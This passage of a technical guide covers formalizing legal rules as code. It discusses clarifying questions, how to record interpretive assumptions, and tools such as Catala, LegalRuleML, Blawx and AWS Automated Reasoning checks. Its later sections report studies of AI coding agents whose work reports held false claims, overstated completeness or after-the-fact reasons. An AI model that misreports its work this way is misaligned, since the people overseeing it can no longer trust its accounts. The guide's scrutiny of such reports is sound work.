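| "reasonably practicable" | A person outside the team that would send the notice, with written reasons | It depends on the facts, and the operator gains from a "no" |
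| Effect of "unless" | The rule's author, once | The doubt is about the sentence, so the facts of a case can't settle it |

Until the author decides what "unless" means in the rule, the program can compute the result under both readings. For example, if the customer records are locked for two weeks, an operator that writes to its users as soon as it recovers the records complies under both.

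## Ask clarifying questions

According to the table above, a person has to settle most open points in the notification rule, such as the rule's author or someone outside the team that sends the notices. Few of these people read formulas, so the questions have to describe concrete cases, which the ambiguity residue already supplies. Each group of disputed cases can become a short scenario with two possible outcomes.

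### Put a case to the person who decides

A formalizer might ask the rule's author to choose between `loss or injury` and `loss or injury or distress`. The author would first have to learn what the variables stand for and what follows from each version. The same question is easier to answer as a case:

> A fault makes users' private messages public for an hour. Nobody loses money or gets hurt, but many users are very upset. The operator could easily have told them but never did. Did the operator break the rule?

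"Yes" means that distress alone counts as harm, and "no" means that it doesn't. The deadline needs a different case:

> On Monday at 9 a.m., thieves start spending money from customers' stolen cards. The operator notices at once and could write to the customers then, but it doesn't write until Tuesday at 3 p.m. Did it break the rule?

The delay is 30 hours, so "yes" fits the 24-hour limit and "no" fits the 72-hour limit.

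Each case is built so that the other open points don't affect the answer. The operator in the first story never writes, so the length of the deadline doesn't matter. In the second, customers lose money, which everyone counts as harm, and the operator notices the theft at once, so it doesn't matter whether the clock starts at the incident or at its discovery. A careless question would combine the two by asking about a case where private messages leak and the operator writes after 48 hours. If the author finds that acceptable, the reason could be that distress doesn't count or that 48 hours is soon enough. The answer rules out only DS among the four candidates.

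Other bad questions fail for different reasons:

| Bad question | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Should it be `hours <= 24` or `hours <= 72`?" | The author has to know what the variable measures and when it starts |
| "What does 'promptly' mean?" | The likely reply, "without undue delay", is another open term |
| "Surely customers should hear within a day?" | The wording suggests the answer, and it concerns good practice instead of what the rule requires |

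An answer about a single case can't determine an exact number. Suppose a program considers only 24 and 72 hours as possible limits, but the rule's author means 48. If the case involves a notice given after 30 hours, the author will accept it and the program will wrongly choose 72. If the delay is 60 hours, the author will reject it and the program will wrongly choose 24. The author therefore needs a way to reply that neither reading is right. For a deadline, it also helps to then ask for the latest acceptable time, which is easier to answer after the author has thought about a specific delay.

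### Start with the question that decides the most cases

Eight of the 48 combinations of facts are in dispute. The two questions decide very different numbers of them:

| Question | Answer | Disputed cases decided | Cases still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the deadline? | 24 hours | 6 | 2 |
| How long is the deadline? | 72 hours | 7 | 1 |
| Does distress alone count? | Yes | 1 | 7 |
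| Does distress alone count? | No | 2 | 6 |

The question about the deadline should come first, because even its less informative answer decides six cases. But this count weights every combination equally, and an operator's real incidents may be distributed differently. Suppose a messaging service has 40 disputed incidents. In 35 of them, messages leaked, users were upset and the notice went out after more than 72 hours. In the other five, users lost money and were notified on the second day. The question about distress decides 35 of these incidents and the question about the deadline only five, so the distress question should come first.

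Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use a general formula for the value of a question. In simplified notation, the value of question a is

V(a) = E[best expected result after the answer] − best expected result without asking

where E averages over the possible answers. For the notification rule, let the result be the number of disputed cases that the formalization gets right, and suppose that all four combinations of readings are equally likely. Without asking, the best guess gets 4.25 of the eight cases right on average. After an answer about the deadline it gets 7.25 right, so that question is worth 3 cases. After an answer about distress it gets 4.75 right, so that question is worth half a case.

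A question has no value if every possible answer leads to the same formalization. The formula doesn't include the burden on the person being asked, which has to be weighed separately.

### What questions did for formalization

*Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty et al., 2026) tests whether clarifying questions improve formalization in Lean. It uses Verina, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks (108 basic and 81 advanced). For each task, a model must write a precondition, which states what inputs the program accepts, and a postcondition, which states what the output must satisfy.

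In the baseline, a model formalized the task description directly. In the other two conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first listed the unresolved choices in the description, asked up to three or ten questions depending on the condition, and wrote a refined description in English for the formalizing model. Another instance of Sonnet 4.6 played the developer, with access to the reference solution and the tests. It answered in at most three sentences and wrote no Lean.

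A formalization passed if both conditions compiled and the benchmark's checks confirmed them:

| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |

GPT-5.6 showed the clearest gain, passing 12 more tasks under either limit, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 12.7 percentage points. The intervals for the other three models include both losses and gains. On the advanced tasks, GPT-5.6 rose from 42.0% to 50.6% with up to ten questions, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 51.9% to 39.5%.

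Claude Sonnet 4.6 got worse overall, even though the descriptions it formalized contained more information. With up to three clarifying questions, it gained 24 tasks and lost 29. The number of its formalizations that compiled fell from 162 to 147, and most of the decline was in the postconditions. Allaham and colleagues conclude that a model can lose clarified information when it translates the richer description into Lean.

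This failure is easy to check for in a legal formalization, because each answer about a case can be used as a test. If the author has said that a notice 30 hours after a card theft breaks the rule, someone can enter those facts into the finished program. If it returns "compliant", the formula doesn't reflect the author's answer.

Some of the gains came from settling what the program should do. For a function that averages two whole numbers, the formula written without questions accepted 1 as the average of 1 and 0. The formula written after the dialogue required exact integer division, which gives 0. A developer could have settled this by saying what the function should return for 1 and 0.

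Other gains had nothing to do with meaning. One task was to find the longest common beginning of two lists of characters. No check had refuted the first formula, but the benchmark could not confirm it, and the dialogue led to a version that it could confirm. One question was how many separate conditions the postcondition should have. A rule's author could not answer that, and the simulated developer could only because it had the reference solution.

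In another dialogue, the agent offered three ways to write the requirement that neighbouring items differ. The simulated developer chose one and added that the others would be acceptable if they were equivalent. A solver could have checked whether they were, which would have made the question unnecessary. It is sensible to ask a person only if the solver finds a case where the options disagree.

Allaham and colleagues did not involve human developers or compare the agent's questions with other ways of choosing questions. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of a well-informed source of answers, but gives little evidence of whether the agent asked the right questions.

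#### Letting a test program find the case

Monty, a tool by Liu and colleagues, shows the user a case found by fuzz testing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to find failures. A test generator runs the Java code on such inputs to sort five candidate formalizations into those that hold on every test and those that fail on at least one.

If each group has a candidate that matches the comment well, the generator searches for a situation in which the two candidates differ. Researchers call this active learning because the program picks the example for the person to judge. Monty considers only situations that the code can produce. For the notification rule, an operator's log of past incidents could supply such cases.

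Questions were rare. In the main set of 416 tasks, only nine led to a question in which one of the two candidates was correct. Monty chose correctly in all nine with GPT-oss as the underlying model, but in only seven with Qwen2.5-Coder, even though the simulated user always had the right answer.

Monty doesn't request clarification when the code satisfies both readings, so the operator that sends every notice within six hours would get no question about "promptly". If a second, slower operator then adopted the same formalization, it would be held to a deadline that nobody had chosen.

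### Training a model to ask

Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to ask better questions about image requests. They started from detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into separate details, hid between one and 15 of them, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model could question a simulated user who had the full description. After any questions, it wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered. The method needs no recorded conversations with people, because the hidden details are already known during training.

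Before training, the assistant recovered 14.8% of the hidden details by guessing. When it could ask one question for each hidden detail, it recovered 27.7%, so its questions added little. After training, it recovered 78.2% with the same number of questions. Training raised recovery by 38 to 58 percentage points across all the conditions with questions. Without questions, the trained version did no better than the original, which suggests that it had learned to ask rather than to guess better.

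The researchers then tested the original and the trained assistant with 76 people. Participants saw a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. They answered an average of 2.81 questions per image with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the original, and the trained assistant's final images resembled the photographs more closely.

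The participants in this task could see the target image, whereas the author of a legal rule may never have thought about leaked messages. One could adapt the method by deleting the definitions from a regulation and rewarding a model for questions that recover them. This would train the model to ask about the kinds of terms that drafters define. It would teach less about "reasonable", which many drafters deliberately leave undefined, so there would be no hidden definition to recover.

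### Minimal correction sets as questions for a lawyer

A formalization can also conflict with decisions that a lawyer already accepts. Suppose the regulator has cleared two operators, both of which could easily have written sooner. One wrote to its users 48 hours after a card theft. The other leaked private messages, which caused only distress, and wrote after 100 hours. A draft formalization makes three assumptions:

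- A: a notice after more than 24 hours is late.
- B: a notice after more than 72 hours is late.
- C: distress alone counts as harm.

These assumptions and the two decisions can't all be true. A minimal correction set is a set of assumptions whose removal restores consistency, and putting any one of them back would bring back a contradiction. The first decision rules out A, and the second rules out keeping both B and C, so the minimal correction sets are {A, B} and {A, C}.

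A lawyer can see that the 24-hour limit must be dropped in either case. The remaining question is whether the regulator cleared the second operator because 100 hours was soon enough or because upset users alone don't trigger the duty.

Wang and colleagues propose a related use for contracts. If the solver finds that a contract neither supports nor contradicts a statement, it would search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict. For the contract that limits the use of information to the purpose of its disclosure, the missing assumption is that the agreement states that purpose. A lawyer can check that quickly, without writing down all the background knowledge that bears on the contract.

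Wang and colleagues describe this as future work and report no trial with lawyers, and nobody else seems to have published one. A trial would have to show that lawyers understand the assumptions the solver lists, and that the list is short enough to read. The solver can list only assumptions that someone has already written as formulas, so a reading that nobody thought of will not appear.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

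Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial product that checks a chatbot's answers against company policy, can prompt clarifying questions. Suppose an employee writes that they work full-time and have been with the company for 18 months, and asks whether they can take parental leave. The chatbot answers yes. Language models translate the exchange into `isFullTime = true`, `tenureMonths = 18` and the claim that the employee is eligible. A solver then checks this against the policy's rule that full-time staff are eligible after more than 12 months, and returns VALID.

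If the models' translations differ too much, the result is `TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS`. It lists the disputed translations under `options` and the cases where they differ under `differenceScenarios`, without giving a verdict on those translations. When one exchange produces several results, AWS ranks `TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS` as the most serious.

Another result, SATISFIABLE, means that the chatbot's answer is right under some conditions and wrong under others, and it comes with one scenario of each kind. The sample code in AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* passes both scenarios to a language model, which writes one to three short questions for the user. The checks only report findings, so the company's own application has to ask the questions.

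#### What the agreement threshold does

The customer can set the agreement threshold anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose that three models translate a message, two of them agree and the third differs. The first translation has a confidence of 0.67 and the second 0.33. Under the documented rules, the outcome depends on the threshold as follows:

| Threshold | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Neither translation gets a verdict, and the customer sees TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS |
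| 0.5 | The majority's translation gets a verdict, and an additional TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS result reports the other |
| 0.3 | Both translations get verdicts, and the ambiguity warning disappears |

Lowering the threshold therefore lets translations with less support go to the solver without making the message clearer. This produces more verdicts and a higher risk of wrong ones. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends lowering the threshold only as a last resort.

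#### Unclear messages and unclear policies

If an employee asks a chatbot "Can they take leave?" without saying who "they" are, the chatbot should ask the employee, who knows the answer. Suppose instead that an employee says they work 36 hours a week, and the policy grants leave to full-time staff without defining "full-time". The message is clear, and no further fact about the employee would settle whether they qualify, so the question should go to whoever is responsible for the policy. In general, if the user has supplied every relevant fact and the verdict still depends on how the policy is read, the ambiguity is in the policy.

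The product's TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS result can come from an unclear message or from a badly prepared formalization, for example if `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService` both stand for length of service. A missing unit can also cause it, because one model may write 5% as 5 and another as 0.05. The policy's editor can fix these faults in the formalization without asking anyone what the policy means.

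Some of the repairs that AWS suggests change what the policy means. One adds to the description of `isFullTime` that the value is true for people who work 40 or more hours a week. The models may then agree, but the person with 36 hours has probably lost the leave, and the number may not come from the handbook. In another example, one rule makes full-time employees eligible for leave and a second excludes everyone in their first six months. AWS suggests merging the rules so that full-time employees have to wait six months, but whoever wrote the handbook might equally have meant to exempt them from the wait.

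The product can also propose new descriptions through its "Resolve ambiguities" function, and a person then accepts or rejects them. The model in VERIMED rewrites requirements in a similar way, and the reviewer faces the same difficulty, because a clear new description doesn't show the reading it excludes. In a text about financial institutions, AWS acknowledges that automated reasoning can't handle ambiguous situations and doesn't suit subjective decisions that need human judgment.

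### How questions go wrong

The person who answers a clarifying question may not have the authority to settle it. An employee who uses a chatbot can't define "full-time" for the company, and an operator's support staff can't decide for the regulator whether distress counts. They may answer anyway, because the program asked. None of these experiments measures how often this happens, because the simulated developer and the simulated Java programmer had the correct answers, and the people in the image study could look at the target.

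AWS's sample chatbot has a related weakness. If the user doesn't answer in time, it resumes anyway, so it may use a reading that a person should have confirmed but didn't. A better version would let the user reply "this isn't for me to decide" and would then forward the question to the person listed for that point in the earlier table.

Answering questions also takes time and patience. In the image study, people answered a median of three questions per image out of a possible 15. With the trained assistant, they gave fewer answers, but its questions were about 21 words longer and their replies about 17 words longer. They read and wrote more in total (267 words against 195) but finished sooner (440 seconds against 534). The study did not measure how much mental effort this took.

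Asking more questions may not help either. With GPT-5.6 as the formalizer, the agent in the Lean experiment asked an average of 2.6 questions under the lower limit and 6.9 under the higher one, and the same number of tasks passed. The dialogues were separate and varied in length, so this comparison doesn't prove that the extra questions were useless. It still suggests asking the most valuable question first, since the person may stop answering after a few.

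The wording of a question can influence the answer. Earlier research found that a change as small as replacing "yes or no" with "no or yes" could reverse a language model's judgement about an insurance claim. None of the experiments in this section measures this effect on people who interpret rules. A test could give two groups the same case and ask one whether the operator broke the rule and the other whether it complied. If many people in both groups answer yes, the wording has influenced them. The facts of the case can also influence the answer. An author who has just read that thieves are emptying accounts will probably want a short deadline, but might accept a longer one if the story is about a broken invoice system.

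Finally, a model may ask about trivia and decide the important points itself. In the image study, which measured this best, the untrained assistant's questions recovered barely a quarter of the missing information. Training improved the questions, but trained assistants that could choose how many to ask tended to ask too few, and they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than with a fixed number. Training with simulated impatient users did not clearly help with impatient users later.

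A reviewer can find choices the model made without asking by comparing its questions with the list of open points. Suppose a model formalizing the notification rule asks only whether to store the delay in hours or minutes and whether to call the users "customers". If the finished rule contains a 24-hour limit, the model chose that deadline without asking.

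## Record the chosen readings with the formal rule

Suppose the rule's author has answered the question about the stolen cards by email, saying that a notice after 30 hours breaks the rule and that 24 hours is the latest acceptable time. The formalizer keeps `hours ≤ 24` in D1 and files the email. A colleague who opens D1 a year later can't tell whether the rule's author chose the number or a language model invented it. The formalizer can prevent this by writing an interpretive assumption, a statement of the reading chosen for an open term and the basis for that choice, and keeping it with the formal rule.

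### What a record contains

A record needs the words of the source, the chosen reading, the rejected readings, the ground or authority, who decided and when, and the cases whose verdict depends on the choice. It also helps to note what should prompt a new look. Here are two records for D1, with invented decisions and dates:

| | Record A1 | Record A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the rule | "promptly" | "an incident that causes harm" |
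| Reading chosen | At most 24 hours; a notice at exactly 24 hours is in time | Financial loss or injury |
| Readings rejected | At most 72 hours; "without undue delay" with no number | Financial loss, injury or distress |
| Ground | Answer from the rule's author to the card-theft case, with 24 hours as the latest acceptable time | No authority found. The ordinary word covers distress; the encoder left it out to avoid mass mailings after brief outages |
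| Decided by, and when | The rule's author, 1 December 2026 | The encoder, 2 December 2026; provisional |
| Cases that depend on it | Loss or injury, practicable notice after more than 24 and at most 72 hours: late, but in time under a 72-hour limit | Distress alone, practicable notice after more than 24 hours or never: no violation, but a violation if distress counts |
| Look again when | A regulator publishes guidance on this duty, or the author amends the rule | The author answers the question about the leaked messages |

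A1 is better supported than A2 because it rests on an answer from the person entitled to give it. A2 rests on the encoder's worry about mailings, so a reviewer with ten minutes should use them to check A2.

If no authority supports a reading, the encoder can at least name the type of argument behind it. Janeček and Sartor list eleven types lawyers use, including ordinary meaning, precedent and purpose. In A2, the encoder notes that the ordinary meaning of "harm" counts against the chosen reading.

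The record should give the actual reason for choosing a reading, even if it is unflattering. Bae had to decide when a Korean company's three-year grace period begins. The statute counts from the year after "the year in which the cause arose", which allows an earlier and a later start. Bae considered the earlier start the more natural reading, but reports choosing it because companies' own disclosures matched it in 280 of the 370 company-years where the two differed. Bae also notes switching to it after seeing that comparison. Readers can therefore tell that the disclosures are weak evidence for this choice, and can look instead at Bae's check on held-out companies.

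The list of cases matters because a bare mention of a choice doesn't tell a reader much. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested how much a reader can learn from the reports that AI coding agents write to their users. A model acting as the reader answered 52.0% of detailed questions correctly with the reports alone, compared with 92.7% with the full record. Human annotators found that the largest group of lost facts was those the reports mentioned without enough detail. Adding only a mention of such a fact did not measurably improve the answers. Adding evidence from the record improved them by about 19 percentage points over the mention alone, although Xu and colleagues picked that evidence with the correct answers in view. Similarly, a reader of the note "Assumed a standard deadline" can't work out what happens to a notice sent after 30 hours.

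### Comments and named parameters

The simplest way to record a reading is in a comment next to the line it explains. A comment can hold every field, but comments are optional. Wu tested a program that collected assumptions only from the comments and documentation in model-written code. It found only 17.6% of the assumptions on the reference lists, even when a match just had to be of the right general kind.

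A named parameter goes further, because a program can read it:

```
NOTICE_HOURS = 24                      # record A1
HARMS = {"financial loss", "injury"}   # record A2
```

Anyone can now change one value and rerun the cases, but a parameter can fail to control what its name suggests. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every finding. The search page still sent its own limit of 100, so the results did not change. Similarly, someone could set `NOTICE_HOURS` to 72 while another line of the program still uses 24.

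Some choices can't be expressed as a parameter. For example, if "unless" excuses a delay instead of cancelling the duty, the rule needs a different structure, so the rejected reading has to be written as a second version of the rule.

### Catala and LegalRuleML

*Catala* places code directly beside the paragraph of the statute it translates, so that a lawyer and a programmer can work on one document. The programmer must also state some choices that would otherwise stay hidden. Section 121 of the US tax code exempts profit from the sale of a home if the seller has lived there for periods adding up to two years. The 2021 version of Catala measures durations in days, so the programmer must specify how many days "two years" are. Someone who lived in the house from 1 January 2024 to 30 December 2025 was there for 730 days, one day short of two calendar years. A Treasury regulation accepts 730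 days, so the programmer can cite it for that choice.

Catala's layout shows which words a line of code comes from, but not which other readings the encoder considered. Its designers aimed it at tax, benefits and similar law, where they expect little need for interpretation. If someone wrote D1 in Catala, "promptly" would appear next to `24`, so a reader could see the encoder's choice but not the reason for it.

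LegalRuleML was designed to record several interpretations of the same rule, each in its own annotation. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) defines it as an XML format for exchanging legal rules between systems. According to Interoperable Europe (2024), each interpretation can be recorded with the agent responsible and their role, the jurisdiction, the logical form of the rule, and further sources that support the interpretation. A reading can also have a start and an end. The format links rules to the provisions they come from, which, according to OASIS, makes rule sets easier to maintain and trace.

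Unlike a deductive rule base, a LegalRuleML file can hold incompatible interpretations because it only describes them. A separate program must choose one and compute verdicts. The format does not require rejected readings to be recorded, so a model that identifies only one reading will produce a valid file containing only that one.

| | Comment | Named parameter | Catala | LegalRuleML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
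| Words of the rule | Free text | At most in the name | The paragraph itself, beside the code | Link to the source |
| Rejected readings | Free text | None | Free text | Alternative formal versions |
| Ground | Free text | None | Free text | Supporting sources, authority |
| Who and when | Free text | None | Free text | Fields for agent, role and time |
| Dependent cases | Free text | Found by changing the value | Found by changing the code | Free text |

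For a small rule, named parameters and a table of records in the same folder are enough. LegalRuleML is worth the extra work when several institutions exchange rules or when courts in different places read the same provision differently.

### "Navigable water" in Blawx

A Canadian experiment shows how much there is to record even in half a page of law. In *Rules as Code vs. ChatGPT*, Perron and Logie (2024) encoded the Canadian Navigable Waters Act's definition of "navigable water". Martin Perron is a lawyer and developer at the Canada School of Public Service, and Anna Logie drafts legislation at the Department of Justice. They used Blawx, an open-source tool in which lawyers build rules from on-screen blocks and a logic program draws the conclusions.

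Under the definition, a body of water that vessels use, or are reasonably likely to use, for certain kinds of transport or travel is navigable in three situations. In one, there is no public access but two or more people own land along the bank. Blawx makes the encoder choose between "it is false that" and "there is no evidence that" the public has access. Perron and Logie chose "it is false that" because the text requires the lack of access as a fact, so a lake whose access nobody has checked does not qualify under this paragraph of the definition. For another condition, that the Crown is the sole owner, they chose "there is no evidence that" because the paragraph does not require anyone to establish it. They explained both choices in the article and recorded some of their modelling decisions in Blawx's comment tool.

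The hardest choice concerned section 2.01, which states "for greater certainty" that navigable water does not include artificial irrigation channels or drainage ditches. Under Canadian drafting convention, such a clause only restates existing law. Perron and Logie concluded that this one probably changes the definition, so they encoded it as an exception. Another legislative counsel, who knew the Act well, then pointed out that some irrigation channels are as large and usable as ordinary navigable waters, and that a court could treat them as navigable. Perron and Logie narrowed the exception to channels that don't resemble navigable waters in size and function.

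Their program now classifies a large irrigation channel as navigable if it meets the rest of the definition, although the Act's text excludes irrigation channels without mentioning size. That may be the right reading, but a user who gets this verdict and looks up section 2.01 will find a sentence that appears to contradict it, and only the article explains why. A record in the form of A1 would list the literal reading as rejected, the colleague's objection as the reason, and large channels as the case that depends on this choice.

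Blawx also separates the facts it is given from the assumptions it makes. When Perron and Logie asked about the Ottawa River, they marked as uncertain whether the government had excluded the river by regulation. Blawx's explanation then listed the absence of such a regulation as an assumption on which the answer depends. Perron and Logie recommend leaving open terms such as "reasonable" out of the code and, where a rule has been interpreted in several ways, writing separate code for each interpretation. They acknowledge that their notes describe the finished code and omit many of the options they considered.

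#### The comparison with ChatGPT

Perron and Logie put similar questions to ChatGPT. The smaller model, GPT-4o mini, correctly answered that the Ottawa River is navigable water, but supported this with a definition that isn't in the Act. When they directed it to section 2.01, it made up the section's text. GPT-4o found both provisions, but treated use by the public as a core requirement, when public access is only one of three alternatives. It also left out the part of the definition about Indigenous peoples. When they gave GPT-4o mini Blawx's explanation and asked it only to summarize, the summary was largely accurate.

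This comparison favours Blawx, because Blawx reasoned from rules and facts that Perron and Logie had entered, and they judged its answers by their own reading of the Act. ChatGPT worked mostly from memory. Giving it a link to the Act reduced the misquotations but did not much improve its conclusions. Both models date from 2024, and a current one would probably quote the Act correctly. But it could still apply section 2.01 to a large channel without mentioning that anyone reads the section differently, and the user would have no record to check for other readings.

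### Change one assumption at a time

A record implies that changing the reading will change the verdicts on certain cases. Anyone can test this by changing only one assumption and rerunning the cases. The table shows this test for D1 on the four cases used to compare it with D2. Notice was practicable in all four. Asterisks mark changed verdicts.

| Facts | D1 | A1 changed to 72 hours | A2 changed to include distress | Both changed |
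|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, notice after 48 hours | Violated | Met* | Violated | Met* |
| Distress only, notice after 100 hours | Met | Met | Violated* | Violated* |
| Distress only, notice after 48 hours | Met | Met | Violated* | Met |
| Loss, notice after 100 hours | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Moving the deadline to 72 hours changes one verdict, and adding distress changes two, as expected from A1 and A2. If the loss case had stayed "violated" after the deadline moved, the code would probably contain another 24.

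The last column shows a limit of the method. Making both changes turns D1 into D2, and the verdict on distress with notice after 48 hours returns to "met". The deadline decides that case if distress counts and has no effect otherwise. A1's list of cases is therefore complete only while A2 stands, so the two records should refer to each other.

An assumption may still matter even if changing it flips none of the four verdicts. If someone deletes "injury" from D1, the verdicts stay the same because nobody in the four cases is hurt. The operator could then leave injured users without a warning, and the test wouldn't catch it. The choice of when the clock starts doesn't affect the verdicts either, since each case gives only a number of hours, but it decides the case of a breach that the operator discovers after a month.

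A solver can fill the first kind of gap by comparing D1 with a copy that omits "injury" and looking for facts on which the two give different results. It returns, for example, an injury with practicable notice after 30 hours, which is then added to the test set. If the solver proves that no such facts exist, the choice makes no difference within the program's variables. This doesn't help with the clock, which D1's variables can't express.

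Comparing verdicts case by case is better than comparing overall scores. Bae applied the size limits that Korea adopted in 2025 to companies' figures from 2015 to 2023. This flipped 407 of 11,691 decisions on company size, but agreement with the companies' disclosures rose only from 85.3% to 85.8% because most of the corrections and new errors cancelled out.

The number of flips does not rank the assumptions by importance, because it depends on which cases someone happened to choose.

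### Incomplete and after-the-fact lists

The easiest way to record the chosen readings is to ask the model that wrote the formalization to list them. No study seems to have measured whether such a list matches the choices in a formalized norm. The closest evidence comes from ordinary programming.

Wu gave language models a prompt and the finished code and had them list the assumptions behind the code, each with alternatives, a reason and the relevant lines of code. The best combination of open models reached an F1 score of 0.82 when a listed assumption only had to match the reference list by category, and 0.66 when it had to describe the same decision. GPT-4o scored 0.81 on the stricter measure, but it had also written the reference lists. The models sometimes missed choices that are barely visible in the code, such as storing user accounts only in memory (`users = {}`). They also listed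 assumptions that were not in the code, such as a one-hour expiry for login tokens.

The models saw the code before they wrote these records, so the "reason" in each record is a reconstruction. If a model explains afterwards that it chose 24 hours "in line with industry practice", that ground is plausible, but nobody relied on it when choosing the number. A reviewer should treat it like A2's ground, as an argument without authority.

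Agents' accounts of their own work are often unreliable in other ways. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports by coding agents against records of what the agents had done, and 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had conceded after a user's challenge, the most common fault was overstated completeness (110 claims). An agent's statement that it has listed all its interpretive choices is also a claim of completeness.

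Specific questions work better than general ones. When asked only to find unfaithful claims in a report, GPT-6 Astra caught 60% of them. A detector built on the same model caught 87% when it checked for the known types of error. In Wu's preliminary tests, a prompt that first asked for each decision the task had not required scored 0.59, while one that asked for a list of assumptions scored 0.41. For a norm, this suggests checking each place where meaning enters: every number, list, dropped word, endpoint, bracket, default and vague predicate. The reviewer then matches these against the records in both directions, to find silent choices, such as a number without a record, and invented records that match no line in the code.

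The questions should also come early. The agents Xu and colleagues studied answered 93.6% of questions correctly when asked directly at the relevant point in their work, far more than they disclosed in their reports. But those questions were about events in the agent's own log, and the reason for choosing 24 may never have been logged.

### Records that go out of date

A correct record can become wrong without any change to the code, and Bae's comparison cases suggest how quickly this can happen. US income tax amounts change every year, and applying the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of 2,000 synthetic returns. German hospitals that fall below a minimum number of operations can keep their entitlement to perform them, depending on whether insurers have "justified substantial doubts". Over four years of decisions, the share of such sites that kept it rose from 34%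 to 64%. An encoder who inferred insurers' practice from the early decisions would have recorded a ground that later decisions undermined.

The "look again when" line lists what to watch for. If a regulator fixes the limit at 72 hours from discovery, A1 and the record for the start of the clock both need successors. The old records should stay, with an end date, because the earlier reading may still apply to an incident from before the change. A model that reads the current text may also treat an expired provision as still in force. The consolidated text of the Korean decree, for example, still has the 2014 transitional provision at its foot, years after its effect ended.

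Changing one reading can also break the record of another. In Wu's experiments, a program rewrote only the lines that belonged to a revised assumption. The result compiled in 83% of tasks, compared with 100% when the model rewrote everything. Most of the failures occurred because another assumption still referred to code that no longer existed. After every change, someone should rerun the cases of all records.

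### Lists that nobody reads

Wu's short programs averaged 3.8 assumptions in about eleven lines. At that rate, a thousand-line formalization would need about 350 records. Legal rules also depend on background assumptions that no one would think to list. Wang and colleagues note that people understand a contractual duty as excluding illegal conduct even if the contract never mentions it, but a formal system has to contain that exclusion explicitly.

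None of these studies measured how many records a lawyer reads before starting to skim, but the number is probably closer to 10 than to 350. The full list can stay with the code, and the reviewer can get only the records that have no authority and change the verdict on a realistic case. By that rule, A2 goes to the reviewer and A1 doesn't. Records that share a ground can also share an entry, so if twenty deadlines rest on one guideline, one entry for the guideline replaces twenty explanations. It also helps to fix shared terms first, since the Australian coders agreed more often after doing so.

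### When a formalization is finished

A formalization is finished when it meets these conditions:

1. Every open point on the list has a record, or the program puts it as a question to a named person.
2. Every number, list, comparison and default in the code leads back to words in the rule or to a record.
3. For every record, someone has changed the reading, run the program and seen a verdict change on a case the record lists. If no such case exists, the record notes this.
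4. Every record names a person with authority over the term, or carries the word "provisional".
5. Someone who did not write the formalization reads the rule and the records, without the code, and correctly predicts the verdicts on a few new cases.

The fifth condition is the most demanding, and it rules out records that mention a choice without explaining it. D1 with its two records fails the first condition because neither record states when the clock starts or whether "unless" cancels the duty. The program also requires an answer on whether notice was practicable, without specifying who should give it.
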